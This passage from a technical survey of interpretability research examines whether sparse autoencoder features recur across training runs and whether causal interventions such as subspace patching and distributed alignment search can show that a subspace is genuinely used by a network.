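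### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion activations in the same order and changing only the initial weights. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent of the other SAEs, and stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent.

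The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE types, 52 per cent of the features in this setting were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. They emphasise these two extremes, but these figures leave 38 per cent of features in neither group.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They were also more superficial. Automatic explanations of them often mentioned substrings, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases, such as "no longer". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy.

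To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing unstable and stable features from the SAE's code. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. This more than compensates for the difference in frequency, since 4 × 0.18 is 0.72, compared with 0.44 for stable features. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on the reconstruction, and on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

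The unstable features still seem to help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the atoms from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its atoms had moved towards directions that recur less often.

Longer training didn't remove the instability. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

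| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each atom, had about a third as many unstable features as TopK at the same reconstruction quality. Much of the instability therefore comes from the method rather than from GPT-2.

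Finally, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features largely disappeared at a wide range of cosine thresholds. SAE training therefore doesn't produce stable features from just any activations. Automatic explanations could still score highly on the random network, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a feature will recur.

### Is the shared subspace more than chance?

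Gerasimov and colleagues' most important claim for this topic is that unstable features still span reproducible subspaces. On this view, different runs recover the same subspace but with different axes, as ICA does with a ring or a Gaussian block.

They first measure how many dimensions the unstable atoms occupy. The effective rank of a set of atoms is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

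where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the atoms. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. For unstable atoms it was 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and for equally large sets of stable atoms 80 to 81 per cent. The unstable atoms are therefore more concentrated, but they still occupy about 450 to 500 dimensions. (Completely random directions don't reach 100 per cent either. By this measure, 768 of them would score about 80 per cent.)

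Next, they take the r directions that capture the most squared length of the unstable atoms in one run, and compare how much those directions capture in that run and in another. They report that the subspace transfers accurately.

This within-run curve is the only reference the paper describes for the real network. It mentions a random baseline only for its artificial data. By chance, a subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions captures 59 to 65 per cent of any atom, so a high figure at that size would mean little. To judge the result, we would need the chance line r/768 in the same plot, especially at small r.

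However, if the two curves are as close as Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, the comparison with the original run already rules out pure chance and indicates real shared structure. Suppose the unstable atoms in each run were 1,536 unrelated random directions, which is close to their actual number. The 384 directions that best fit one run's atoms would capture about 79 per cent of those atoms but only 50 per cent of another run's, so the gap between the curves would be large.

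Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable atoms from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between about 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Calling every atom unstable would score only about 0.2. But a logistic regression uses a single direction in activation space, so the result shows only that unstable atoms lean the same way in every run, not that they share a subspace of 450 dimensions.

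Some structure is probably reproducible, but we don't know how much. The closest measurement with a stated chance level is for GPT-2, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where a 455-dimensional subspace achieved 22 per cent of the possible gain. That measurement used different atoms, so the figure for the unstable atoms could be higher or lower.

We also don't know where the shared structure comes from. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any method that reconstructs them will favour the high-variance directions. A useful control would replace the unstable atoms' subspace with the leading principal components of the activations, or with a subspace that stable atoms span. If the replacement captured the unstable atoms of another run equally well, the original subspace would not be specific to the unstable atoms.

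Even if runs agreed perfectly on a 450-dimensional subspace, we would learn very little about any particular feature, because an orthonormal basis inside the subspace could still be rotated through 450 × 449/2 = 101,025 independent angles.

### A plane with twenty features

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary in 32 dimensions to show that unstable atoms can arise in this way. It has 80 features with generic directions and 20 more that lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the spark condition that guarantees unique sparse codes.

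TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about 25 per cent of runs and matched the true directions poorly. But their atoms spanned subspaces that were more similar between runs than random subspaces are. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs can find a subspace without finding the individual features in it.

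The low reappearance rate suggests that the SAEs only partly found the plane itself. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25 per cent of the time. If each run had placed 20 atoms in the plane at random, almost every atom would have had a match in another run, because the chance of missing all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. We would expect a rate of 25 per cent if the other run had a single atom in the plane. Most of the learned atoms therefore probably pointed well out of it. This is consistent with the measurement by Gerasimov and colleagues, who report only that the learned block had a lower effective rank than the generic features, not that its rank was two.

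The data also contain enough information to identify the 20 features. If every feature is equally likely to occur, about a third of the activations contain exactly one feature from the plane. Subtracting the other seven features from such an activation leaves the exact direction of the one in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar method. They took activations where exactly one unstable atom was active, added that atom back to the reconstruction error, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's atoms were.

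The axes of this plane are therefore identifiable, but the SAE fails to find them. In a uniform ring or a Gaussian block, no method could find the axes. When atoms in a real network differ between runs but seem to span the same subspace, the axes may be unidentifiable, or the SAE may have failed to find them. A better method would help only if the axes are identifiable.

### When every run makes the same mistake

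If an SAE's loss had a single best dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its features, and every run found it, all runs would learn the same features. We can therefore claim that training identifies individual features only if those features are stable across runs.

The requirement applies to each feature separately, because a dictionary can contain the correct features along with unstable extras. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data with 80 true features. The 80 best-matching atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features. The average between runs was only 0.77, but it covers all 160 atoms, including the 80 that had no true feature left to match.

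But stability isn't enough, because a bias in the method affects every run. In the conference paper, Meinecke and colleagues applied their test to magnetic recordings of a person's brain while music switched on and off every 30 seconds. Of the three reliable components, one followed the music, one was a slow drift that always occurs in such recordings, and one was a measurement artifact. They acknowledge that their test can't separate artifacts from meaningful components, since both are stable.

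Leask and colleagues describe a bias of this kind in SAEs. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An SAE with six atoms needs two to describe a blue square, but one with nine atoms needs only one if it learns an atom for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even if colour and shape are independent. Training could produce the same "blue square" atom with every seed, although the network has no such feature. Similarly, the SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would blend correlated features in every run, because the blended dictionary has a lower loss.

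In an extreme case, dictionaries could agree perfectly across runs yet contain no information about the network. This would happen if every run fixed the atoms at the same random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs whose atoms stay fixed at random directions while the rest of the SAE trains. When a classifier could use five atoms to detect a concept, these SAEs scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones.

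Pooling the most reproducible atoms from many runs doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps any error common to all the runs. Repeating the analysis with a different type of SAE, a different dictionary size or different text is a stronger test, because some errors will change, but it still can't reveal an error that all the methods share. For example, TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but a "blue square" atom also helps them by freeing one of the k places for another feature.

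## Can a causal intervention show that a subspace is the network's own?

Rerunning a method can't reveal an error common to every run, and it can't show whether the network uses a subspace. Interventions test this use more directly, because researchers change the activation inside the subspace and measure the effect on the output. If the output changes as predicted, the subspace can influence the behaviour. It is harder to show that the network normally relies on that subspace, because other subspaces may pass the same test.

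### Subspace patching and DAS

Subspace patching runs the network on a base input, replaces the part of its activation that lies in a subspace with the same part from a source input, and lets the later layers continue. If the columns of P are perpendicular axes of length one for the subspace, the new activation is

x_new = x_base + PPᵀ(x_source − x_base).

Patching leaves the component perpendicular to the subspace at its value from the base input. Rotating the axes inside the subspace doesn't change the projection PPᵀ, so patching can identify at most the subspace.

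Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, learns which subspace to patch. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm with a hypothesised variable, such as whether a repeated name comes first or second in a sentence. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the algorithm predicts the output for the base if the variable took its value from the source. DAS then adjusts an orthogonal matrix by gradient descent until swapping k of the rotated coordinates produces that output. The network and the algorithm stay fixed during this training (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

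The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the output the hypothesized algorithm predicts. Several papers dispute the inference, made in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements that algorithm.

### Changing the output through an unused label

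Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is a label, 1 or −1, that the later layers ignore. The second affects the output but is always 0. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) adds √2·v = (1, 1), because the two activations differ by √2 along v. The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, and this changes the output even though that coordinate never carried the label. Patching either coordinate alone would have left the output unchanged.

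Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. They also construct a small network in which such a patch works perfectly. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs

2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The third coordinate carries the signal, so patching it from an input x′ changes the output to x′. But patching along the perpendicular direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), which also produces the output x′.

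Infinitely many other directions succeed too. A direction v of length one gives the right output whenever

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1,

where the first factor measures how strongly v responds to the input and the second how strongly it moves the output. This single equation leaves a whole curve of solutions, and DAS could return any point on it.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used the name-completion task about Mary and John from the tests of NDM, in which the model has to supply the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward block (MLP) in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

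Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for this position signal, once in the MLP's hidden neurons and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later layer, so for that case they limited the connected dimensions to the 192 that three name-copying heads read.

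The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the average logit difference in favour of the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the average difference now favours the incorrect name.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
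| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

DAS found a doubtful direction in the MLP and a convincing one in the residual stream. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the disconnected part. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention between the two names, which was computed without DAS.

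Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The effect doesn't require trained MLP weights either, since the researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing those weights with random matrices. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a signal through the residual stream.

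### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. In the small network, Makelov and colleagues consider the third coordinate the correct direction, but when Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

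That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expect the effect to shrink further. But the corrected test also gives the full effect for (1, 1, 0)/√2, so they are right that the test is unreliable in this network, though not for the reason they give.

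They also point out that the network computes x − x + x after a rotation of its hidden coordinates. It contains two positive copies of the input, and either could count as the representation of x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains meaningful signals that happen to cancel.

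The two groups also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 evidence is. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a drop in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would count as a 50 per cent reduction on the logit measure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

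A further experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, gives weaker evidence. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer and would probably fail on any other fact.

Despite the dispute, both groups locate the position signal in the same place. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, IIA was 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. A dormant direction can be useful for controlling the output. But the −8 per cent for the whole MLP is strong evidence against the MLP direction as an explanation of the network's normal computation, and this evidence doesn't depend on how we divide the direction into parts.

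### What happens in the complement

In the two-coordinate example, the direction (1, −1)/√2 also carries the label, and patching along it moves the second coordinate by −1. If we patch both directions, the second coordinate stays at 0. The original patch worked only because it left the component along (1, −1)/√2 at its base value. It also produced (0, 1), an activation that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

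Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version. For small changes, the effects of replacing each perpendicular part of an activation add up to the effect of replacing the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. Applied to the GPT-2 results, this means the complement had an opposing effect of about 55 percentage points in the MLP and 17 in the residual stream, so even the convincing direction has a somewhat inflated effect.

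DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the effect grows. In the small network, intervening on the direction with the largest effect, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), changes the output 2.08 times as much as replacing the whole activation. An objective that rewards larger changes would score this direction above the third coordinate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this inflation at the last activation before the output. On a film-review task, the DAS direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B had 3.0 times the effect of the whole activation, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that DAS has isolated the variable. But a direction with no excess can still be wrong, since the third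 coordinate and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both match the effect of the whole activation exactly.

A subspace doesn't define a patch until we also choose its complement, which the patch holds fixed. In the earlier example of a network with activation (a + b, b), patching the direction of feature a gave that feature the wrong value because the patch held the perpendicular direction fixed, as DAS does. Holding b's own contribution fixed instead gives (a′ + b, b), the intended result.

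A patch can also fail on a subspace that the network uses. Suppose a network stores two copies of a feature and responds if either is on. Switching off one copy has no effect while the other, in the complement of the patched subspace, is still on.

### Connecting two unrelated features

A patch can mislead even without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that connect two features the network uses separately. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and another, which is active in normal use, changes the output. The paper's motivating example is a false rule that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

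Suppose the first coordinate is gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and the second is number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and the verb depends only on number. The base is a man at (−1, −1) and the source is a woman at (1, −1). With a linear map that isn't a rotation, we can replace the base's gender with the source's while holding "number minus gender" fixed instead of number. That difference is 0 for the base, so the result is (1, 1) and the verb becomes plural. The verb changes only because of the complement we chose to hold fixed, but the patch makes it look as though gender controls the verb. The new activation also looks normal, since it is the one for a plural female subject.

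This is harder with a rotation, but still possible. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0), halfway between singular and plural, so the verb would flip only if gender varied more than number. Because a rotation uses the same vector to read from the source and to change the base, the patch would also respond to a difference in number between two women, which a control test could detect. The other patch reads only gender, so it would pass that test.

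Sutter and colleagues found parasite features with DAS in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Their definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, and they acknowledge that causal independence is hard to define precisely.

### Alignment maps without limits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, it can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that the inputs are countable, that different inputs have different activations, and that every layer has activations that produce each possible output. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the base and source inputs from their activations and returning an activation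 that gives the required answer. Darmois's construction is similar, because it also succeeds only when the function is unrestricted.

To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network to detect when two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal. With orthogonal maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two candidate algorithms, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores the variables would therefore depend on the map. With nonlinear maps, IIA even exceeded 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

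They repeated the experiment with the name-completion task on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. In the largest model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training at roughly the same rate as the model's accuracy. This makes linear maps more informative here. However, their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

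### Many explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms built from simpler logic gates and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

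They also tried the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting the neurons. They found 85 such parts, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

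These counts may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so few interventions could rule out a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that part had only three neurons in each hidden layer. On the other hand, they considered only groups of whole neurons, and allowing rotated subspaces could only add candidates.

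Joshi and colleagues note that a successful intervention shows that one mechanism exists, but calling it "the mechanism" implies that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies a narrower form of uniqueness. It takes the subspaces and the algorithm as given and examines which changes of representation preserve the match for every algorithm with those subspaces. The result can show how much freedom remains once we have the right subspaces, but not whether DAS has found them.

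### Which checks narrow the candidates?

An intervention should at least be tested on new inputs. Such tests exposed the nonlinear maps that worked only for familiar names, but not the MLP direction in GPT-2, which kept its effect on new sentences. It is also useful to patch between inputs that share the hypothesised variable but differ in other ways, because this should change nothing.

The complement, meaning everything in the activation outside the learned subspace, also needs testing. Researchers can patch the whole activation at the same place, then patch only the complement. If patching the whole activation has little effect, or patching the complement strongly moves the output the opposite way, success with the subspace is weak evidence that it is the network's own. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch as it can bypass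 an MLP, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

Limiting the alignment map to rotations excludes lookup tables and makes it harder to connect unrelated features, but it also prevents DAS from isolating features whose directions aren't perpendicular. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) combines this limit with other controls. It compares the learned subspace with random ones and counts only the effect above a baseline that needs no real mechanism. It also tests whether separate subspaces affect separate behaviours, and whether a subspace learned on one type of input works on another.

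Agreement with an unsupervised split would be stronger evidence, because such a split isn't chosen for having large effects. Huang and Hahn argue that NDM should avoid the patching illusion for this reason. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 carry the same label, so a method that minimises dependence should not separate them. But NDM's merging threshold doesn't guarantee this, because a binary label accounts for at most 0.69 nats of shared information, well below what the threshold for GPT-2 allowed even two 32-dimensional blocks to share.

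We can measure agreement by calculating how much of a DAS direction's squared length lies in each unsupervised block. A random direction in GPT-2 Small would have about 8 per cent in a block of 64 dimensions. A direction that combines gender with number should be divided between two blocks if the split has separated those features. But the network could still not use a direction that lies entirely in one block, so this check can't replace the interventions.

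None of these checks searches directly for a rival subspace. One could do so by training DAS again inside the orthogonal complement of the first subspace. In the small network, if the first run found the third coordinate, the second could find (1, 1, 0)/√2, which works just as well. Failing to find a rival would be weaker evidence than finding one, because training can get stuck and a rival need not be perpendicular to the first subspace. Rerunning DAS from different starting points and reporting the principal angles between the results would cover some of the remaining cases.
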